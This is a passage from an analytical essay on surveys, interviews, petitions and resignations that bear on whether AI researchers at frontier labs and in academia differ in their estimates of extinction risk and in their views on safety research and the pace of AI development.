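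The typical company researcher and the typical academic therefore can't be far apart, but the two groups could still differ moderately and have the same median, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 51 percent of people in industry gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance and 30 percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance, while the shares among academics were 65 and 45 percent. Academics would clearly be more worried, yet both medians would be 5 percent.

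People in industry were also the most underrepresented group that Grace and colleagues found, 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. If those who replied resemble those who didn't, this can't have distorted the overall median, because combining two groups with the same median gives that median whatever their sizes. It's harder to say whether they do, since company researchers who are free to answer an outside survey about extinction may not be typical of their colleagues.

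The bigger problem is that "industry" groups researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI with people who detect fraud for a bank. Suppose ten of every hundred industry respondents work at a frontier lab, one of the few companies building the most capable models, and the other ninety answer the five-outcome question as ESPAI's respondents did overall. Even if all ten lab researchers put the chance of the worst outcome at 50 percent, only about 44 of the hundred would answer 10 percent or more, and the industry median would still be 5 percent.

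The UCL survey has the same limitation. About 3 percent of its respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, and Karanam reports that this share was consistent between academia and industry. If a little under a quarter of the 3,718 answers came from outside universities and research organizations, as in the full sample, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 0.7 points. A difference between 3 and 6 percent would have been visible, but a difference confined to a few labs would not.

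The sectors did differ on other subjects. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype (7 percent against 4) or jobs (9 against 7) as their main worry, and less likely to name environmental harm (0 against 2). Some of these differences could be luck, because the team had about fifty categories of worry, and comparing two sectors on all of them at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce two or three false differences. The gap on hype is too large to explain that way. The paper gives no significance test for jobs.

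O'Donovan and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers on whether AI companies should need the creator's explicit permission to train their models on public text or images. Forty-seven percent of academics and 43 percent of industry researchers would require it. These results don't support Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), which described the two groups as disagreeing about whether companies may train on any public text or images.

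Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that AI experts at colleges and universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies would use AI responsibly. Two researchers who both put the chance of extinction at 5 percent can still disagree about whether a particular company will behave well. In the available surveys, working in industry is more closely associated with people's views of companies, hype and public fears than with their estimates of extinction risk.

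### Twenty-five interviews

A set of interviews from August and September 2025 does cover frontier labs separately. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Some people expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds successively better AI until humans are no longer needed in the process.

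The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes. The team found seven of them by searching for papers with terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through conference workshops on related subjects, such as self-improving models and AI agents for science. The other ten came through professional contacts or earlier interviewees, whom the team had asked to recommend people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier labs and four had previously. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and the other five worked for other companies or nonprofits.

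Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because they thought it would speed up everything else, including the other dangers.

They disagreed more about whether explosive growth would happen, and here employer seemed to matter. Lab researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path from today's coding assistants to AI that does research by itself. Academics were more skeptical, and several expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field. But one professor saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a PhD student's work, and one lab researcher expected gradual change and objected to the "all or nothing view of it".

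The interviewees also described very different workplaces. All the lab researchers said colleagues regularly discuss AI that improves itself, and that their leaders encourage it. In universities, the subject could be embarrassing. One doctoral student said anyone who raises it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Interviews like these are good at uncovering reasons. They show that some lab researchers and some academics see the same evidence differently, and how each side explains the other. But they can't tell us how common either view is, for several reasons:

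- **Selection.** The team looked for people who had published on self-improving AI or had thought hard about it. Twenty out of 25 is therefore no estimate of what 80 percent of the field believes. Even the direction of the bias in the divide is unclear, since an academic who writes about self-improvement may take it more seriously than most academics do, or may have written to attack it.
- **Size.** Suppose six of the seven lab researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path. Even with random samples and no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in eight.
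- **Coding.** Field alone devised the categories for the interviews, and a language model sorted interviewees into positions for the charts. The team did not measure how often a second human coder would have agreed.
- **Subject.** The interviewers did not ask for a probability of extinction. A researcher may expect an intelligence explosion and think it will go wonderfully.

Interviewees also said that their colleagues mostly agreed with them. They may be right, but the NLP survey showed that researchers can badly misjudge their peers' views.

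### A thousand signatures

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to control the pace of automated AI development. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

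Hardly any lab employees signed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. More signed the July 2026 list nine months later, but that doesn't necessarily mean they had become alarmed. The October statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The October figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), and the July figures come from a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

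| Employer | Signed in October 2025 | Signed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google (2025: Google DeepMind only) | 5 | 191 |
| Meta | 0 | 62 |

The second statement drew almost ninety times as many signatures from Anthropic's staff as the first had nine months earlier. A better explanation than increased worry is that the second statement was much easier to sign. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it calls for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary, but doesn't call on any company to slow down now.

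The companies' leaders also supported the July statement. None of the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had signed in October, but the July signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Employees who signed were therefore agreeing with their bosses, but 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, so some may have seen a risk in giving their names.

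The share of lab employees who signed depends almost entirely on whom we count. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put OpenAI's workforce at fewer than 10,000 and that of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at nearly 200,000. On those figures, at least 3.3 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed on the first day, but only about 0.1 percent of Alphabet's, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier models. Counting only researchers would raise both shares, but we would then also have to exclude the signatories who aren't researchers, who include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Many people on the list give no job title.

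The main problem is that we don't know why the other employees didn't sign, and even a perfect count of employees wouldn't solve it. Some may think the danger is imaginary. Others may never have seen the statement, may dislike petitions, or may have wanted a much stronger text.

Signing doesn't reveal much about a person's views either. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some signatories' comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Neither comment gives a probability of extinction, and the request doesn't require signatories to have one in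 mind.

### Two warnings from Anthropic

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, while judging current models to be low-risk.

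Both had signed the July statement, worked for the same company, and considered extinction a serious possibility, but only Coxon resigned. Whether someone resigns depends not only on how likely they think extinction is, but also on how they judge their employer and whether they think they can do more good inside or outside the company. Someone who puts the risk at 50 percent may stay to work on reducing it.

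Hubinger's estimate is far above ESPAI's median of 5 percent for a whole century, even though ESPAI's question also covers permanent disempowerment. But we can't attribute the difference to working at Anthropic, since safety specialists elsewhere also give much higher estimates than ML authors do.

We also can't learn anything about the typical employee from a resignation like Coxon's without knowing how many of his colleagues shared his fears and stayed, and how many left for the opposite reason. Reporters are unlikely to cover a researcher who quits because the company talks too much about extinction.

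If many worried people did leave, the labs' remaining staff could appear less worried on average without anyone changing their mind. For example, if eight members of a ten-person team put the risk at 5 percent and two put it at 50 percent, the mean is 14 percent. If those two resign, it falls to 5 percent.

### Why employers might differ

If a good survey found that lab researchers and academics give different estimates, at least four explanations would be plausible, and they don't all predict a difference in the same direction.

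| Explanation | Predicted estimates at the labs | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People choose employers that fit their views | Higher at a lab known for safety work, lower at one that attracts optimists | The difference exists before people are hired |
| Insiders see unreleased systems | Higher if the systems alarm them, lower if the safeguards impress them | Outsiders' estimates move the same way once the systems are public |
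| Pay and loyalty shape opinion | Lower | People's estimates rise after they leave |
| Colleagues influence one another | Closer to whatever most colleagues already think | Newcomers drift toward their colleagues' views |

Some of Field and colleagues' lab interviewees mentioned the first explanation, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. These people believe in powerful AI, but they don't necessarily expect it to kill everyone. Someone who does expect that has good reason either to refuse a job at a lab or to join its safety team. So people's choice of employer could make views more divided within labs than within universities, even if the average view were the same in both.

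Access to unreleased systems mainly affects expectations about speed. One former lab researcher told the interviewers that people inside the labs have seen how fast AI has progressed and how earlier objections turned out to be wrong. This doesn't necessarily make them more afraid of extinction. Between 2022 and 2023, ML authors moved their forecast for HLMI 13 years closer but barely changed their answers to the direct questions about extinction risk.

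Pay at AI labs is large enough to matter. Fortune (2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI can earn more than $10 million a year, and accepting that much must be uncomfortable for anyone who thinks the work will probably end in disaster. Skeptical interviewees, by contrast, said that labs depend on investors and therefore gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. That would raise forecasts of AI's power, and perhaps of its danger too, since a system that could destroy humanity would have to be very capable. If talk of an intelligence explosion can damage an academic's reputation or grant application, some academics may state lower estimates than they believe.

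Influence among colleagues is the explanation most directly relevant to polarization, because it can strengthen the divide between the groups without moving either group's average. In the first section's example, the two lab researchers gave estimates of 10 and 20 percent, the two university researchers gave 0 and 10 percent, and employer explained half of the variance. If each person moves halfway toward their own workplace's average, the lab estimates become 12.5 and 17.5 percent and the university estimates become 2.5 and 7.5 percent. The averages are still 15 and 5 percent, but employer now explains 80 percent of the variance.

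These influences can also cancel out. If access to unreleased systems raised lab researchers' estimates by 5 points and loyalty lowered them by 5, a survey would show no gap even though both influences were real. ESPAI's equal medians therefore don't rule out that employers affect what researchers think.

### A survey that records the employer by name

No published survey has repeated an extinction question and reported researchers' answers by named employer. We therefore can't tell whether views at the labs differ from those elsewhere, or whether any gap has grown since 2016. Grace and colleagues compared industry with academia only for 2023, and even a repeated comparison would miss a change within industry.

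ESPAI's organizers could partly answer this question fairly easily, because papers usually print their authors' affiliations. If they can still link answers to names, they could sort each round's participants into those at frontier labs, other companies and universities. That would miss lab employees who don't publish, and there may be more of them in future. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as companies come to dominate AI research, commercial secrecy could make researchers' views harder to hear.

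Comparing individual companies would take many more people. If answers vary as much as they did on the any-cause question in 2023, a survey needs about 330 respondents from each of two employers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference in their means. At ESPAI's response rate of 15 percent, the organizers would have to invite about 2,200 people from each. They would do better to draw a smaller random sample from a full list of research staff and work hard to get replies. This would also provide the denominator that petitions lack.

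To find out why researchers' views differ by employer, the survey would have to follow the same people as they change jobs, recording their answers before they join a lab, after a year or two there, and again if they leave. An outside organization would need to hold the data and publish only group results, since few people would tell their employer frankly how likely they think its products are to cause human extinction.

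## Do disagreements about extinction match disagreements about policy?

Two researchers can disagree about the risk of extinction and still support the same policies. Suppose one puts the risk at 5 percent and the other at 20, and both think that more safety research would cut it by a tenth. Both then have a reason to support the research. Researchers who agree about the risk can also disagree about policy. If two researchers both put it at 5 percent, one might support slowing development because it would leave more time to test each system, lowering the risk to 4 percent. The other might oppose it, expecting the risk to rise to 6 percent because only careful developers would slow down.

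A wide range of risk estimates divides a field less if people at both ends want similar policies. It therefore matters how strong issue alignment is, which is how well a person's answer on one question predicts their answers on others.

### Broad support for safety research

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, ESPAI's organizers asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". They defined safety research as research aimed mainly at reducing AI's potential risks rather than improving its capabilities. Grace and colleagues report that 49 percent of 167 respondents wanted safety research prioritized more in 2016, 68 percent of 263 in 2022, and 70 percent of 1,329 in 2023.

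The rise between 2016 and 2022 is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise between 2022 and 2023 could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the change therefore came before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023. The question's wording can't explain the change either. The only difference was an extra example about bias in AI, and the half of the 2023 respondents who saw it gave the same answers as the rest.

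ML authors now agree more about whether safety research should get higher priority. The chance that two randomly chosen respondents disagreed about this fell from 50 percent in 2016 to 42 percent in 2023.

Support also extends well beyond the most worried researchers. Even if the 38 percent who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10 percent chance in 2023 all wanted more priority for safety research, they could account for only 38 of the 70 points. At least 32 percent of respondents must therefore have wanted more priority for it while putting the risk below 10 percent, which is about half of everyone below that level. (The organizers put the safety question to only about half of the participants, but they chose them at random, so the percentages should carry over.)

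But it is easy for respondents to answer "more." They don't have to choose what should receive less attention in exchange, and the definition of safety research is broad enough to include the concerns of someone who worries only about biased hiring software. They also answer relative to current priorities, which change. If society already did more safety research in 2023 than in 2016, a researcher who answered "more" both times wanted a higher level the second time.

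Most respondents rated Stuart Russell's problem of badly specified goals as at least very important, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents generally didn't consider it more valuable to work on today. Many researchers evidently want more safety research without wanting work on this problem to come first.

Other surveys find agreement on fairly mild requests. Almost all of UCL's respondents thought regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the 1,013 AI experts in the Pew Research Center's survey were more optimistic about AI than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation. Neither result shows how much regulation these people would accept, or whether they would accept limits on their own research.

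### Faster or slower?

ML authors agree much less about how fast AI should advance. In 2023 ESPAI's organizers asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future":

| Preferred rate | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

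Among respondents, 35 percent preferred slower progress and 39 percent preferred faster progress, but they don't appear to form two camps. The answers have one broad peak around "somewhat slower" and "current speed", and about four in five respondents chose one of the three middle options.

We can't tell from the published shares whether the 35 percent who preferred slower progress mostly belonged to the 38 percent who gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance. All of the first group could belong to the second, or the two groups could have no members in common. If we treat each answer as a yes or no, the correlation between them could be anything from −0.57 to 0.94.

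For safety research, the same calculation gives a maximum correlation of 0.51. Because 70 percent of respondents are in favor, many supporters must come from the less worried group, which limits how closely support can follow risk estimates. The pace question has no such limit, so it is a better place to look for opposing sides.

The organizers told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes one of the main objections to slowing down, that competitors might not. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favored a slower pace, but they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Someone with that view could answer "somewhat slower" to ESPAI and still oppose a law that slowed down only their own country.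 The question therefore measures what pace researchers would prefer but not which policies they would support to achieve it.

### Why the pace results don't form a trend

Two later surveys also covered the pace of AI development. Tech Brew reports that about four in ten of UCL's respondents in 2024 disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 percent agreed. The other survey, which Sandle reported on in November 2026, was about slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

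| Survey | What researchers judged | Slower, or against speed | Faster, or for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2023 | The rate of progress that would make them most optimistic | 35% | 39% |
| UCL, 2024 | Developing AI as quickly as possible | about 40% | 29% |
| Reported in November 2026 | Slowing or stopping frontier AI development | more than half | – |

Read from top to bottom, the table seems to show researchers turning against fast development. But the questions are too different for that conclusion.

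UCL's respondents were judging whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible, so a researcher who was happy with the current pace, or who wanted to go only somewhat faster, could disagree. If the UCL team had put its question to ESPAI's respondents in 2023, the 16 percent who wanted much faster progress would probably have agreed, and some of the 23 percent who wanted somewhat faster progress might have too. Agreement could have been anywhere between 16 and 39 percent. UCL's 29 percent falls in the middle of that range, so it doesn't suggest that support for speed had dropped.

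"Slowing" is ambiguous too, because it can mean slower than today's pace or slower than AI would otherwise advance. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi makes this point about the July 2026 statement by lab employees. thezvi thinks most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the statement's opponents want it to, only without a far more extreme acceleration. On this reading, the two sides use "fast" and "slow" for different speeds and disagree less than their slogans suggest.

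The ambiguity could produce a majority for slowing down without anyone changing their mind. ESPAI's options were relative to the current speed, and 27 percent of respondents chose the current speed. If those people later expected AI to accelerate, they might well say in another survey that they favored slowing it down. Together with the 35 percent who already preferred slower progress, they would make up 62 percent.

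The word "frontier" also matters, because a researcher who works on crop disease or medical images can favor slowing the most advanced systems without expecting any effect on their own work. ESPAI's question covered global AI progress as a whole, which includes the respondent's own field.

It is also unclear who ran or paid for the survey reported in November 2026, how many researchers took part, how they were chosen, what share of those invited replied and what they were asked. Any of these could affect the result. For example, if 35 percent of researchers favored slowing down, and they were 1.9 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 51 percent of the replies. The headline also combines slowing with stopping. A field in which 50 percent want to slow down and 3 percent want to stop is very different from one in which those figures are reversed.

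Still, opinion may have shifted considerably since 2023. The newer survey came after three years of rapid progress, and Sandle calls it a sign that unease about the pace has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The organizers of ESPAI or the UCL survey would have to repeat their earlier questions to find out how far it has spread.

### Expecting AGI, and wanting it

In the UCL survey, respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to favor fast development, which suggests that researchers who take AGI seriously don't necessarily want to slow down.

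Among those who thought AGI inevitable, the roughly 5 percent who named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry could all have opposed fast development while many of the others favored it. Believing that AGI is coming can make people impatient for its benefits or afraid of its dangers, and it can make slowing down seem pointless.

Thinking AGI inevitable can't be very closely linked to favoring the fastest development, either. Since 51 percent thought AGI inevitable and 29 percent favored the fastest development, at least 43 percent of those who thought AGI inevitable did not favor the fastest development.

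In a 2025 survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 of its members about AGI as a research goal. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77 percent gave priority to designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23 percent to pursuing AGI directly. This apparent caution may have little to do with extinction, since many may have ranked AGI second because they doubted that anyone knew how to build it. In the same survey, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 53 percent of them both gave priority to an acceptable risk-benefit profile and doubted that scaling would produce AGI.

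The choice was also lopsided, since hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. And ranking AGI second does not imply wanting to stop work on it. A member could prefer to spend public money on reliable medical software and still object strongly to a ban on AGI research.

Many researchers don't treat risks and benefits as opposing sides. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who grouped respondents by their pattern of answers about both. The largest group, 41 percent, saw high risks and high benefits. Another 21 percent were mainly positive, and 10 percent were skeptical. A high estimate of AI's risks therefore often goes with high hopes for it, which makes it hard to guess how fast a person thinks AI should be developed. The method assigns people to groups even if opinion varies smoothly, so the percentages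 aren't evidence that separate camps exist.

### Putting the answers side by side

No published survey of ML authors appears to have compared individuals' estimates of extinction risk with their own answers on policy. Field's survey came closest, by correlating the view that catastrophic risks are overstated with the view that technical researchers should be concerned about them. But someone can agree that researchers should be concerned and still oppose every proposed restriction on AI.

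Open answers don't help much either. When the UCL team asked researchers for their greatest worry, 4 percent of the answers concerned regulation, but the coders grouped "too little, too much, or problematic AI governance" into one category. That 4 percent could therefore include both people who want much stricter rules and people who want hardly any.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes a survey better suited to the task. It would ask AI experts in the United States and China what the risks are and which methods for addressing each are most promising. The paper predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority" at first, but says views will converge as the risks become more apparent. Both predictions are guesses. ESPAI has already found a clear majority for giving safety research more priority, and clearer evidence of danger could just as well divide researchers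 over what to do, even if it brought their risk estimates together.

In ESPAI, the same people answered the five-outcome question and the question about safety research, so an analyst could run a first test by calculating the correlation between the two answers in the public data for each year, 2022 and 2023. Because most people want more safety research, it would be best to use all five response options, from "much less" to "much more", to capture how strongly they support it.

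With about 1,300 respondents in 2023, an analyst would have a good chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.08. A change in the correlation from 2022 to 2023 is harder to detect because only 263 people answered the safety question in 2022. The change would have to be about 0.2 for an analyst to have the same chance of detecting it.

It would be more revealing to compare risk estimates with preferred pace, the question on which respondents disagreed most. ESPAI's 2023 data could show whether researchers who gave higher estimates of extinction risk also wanted to slow down, but not whether that connection had grown stronger, because the organizers had not asked about pace before.
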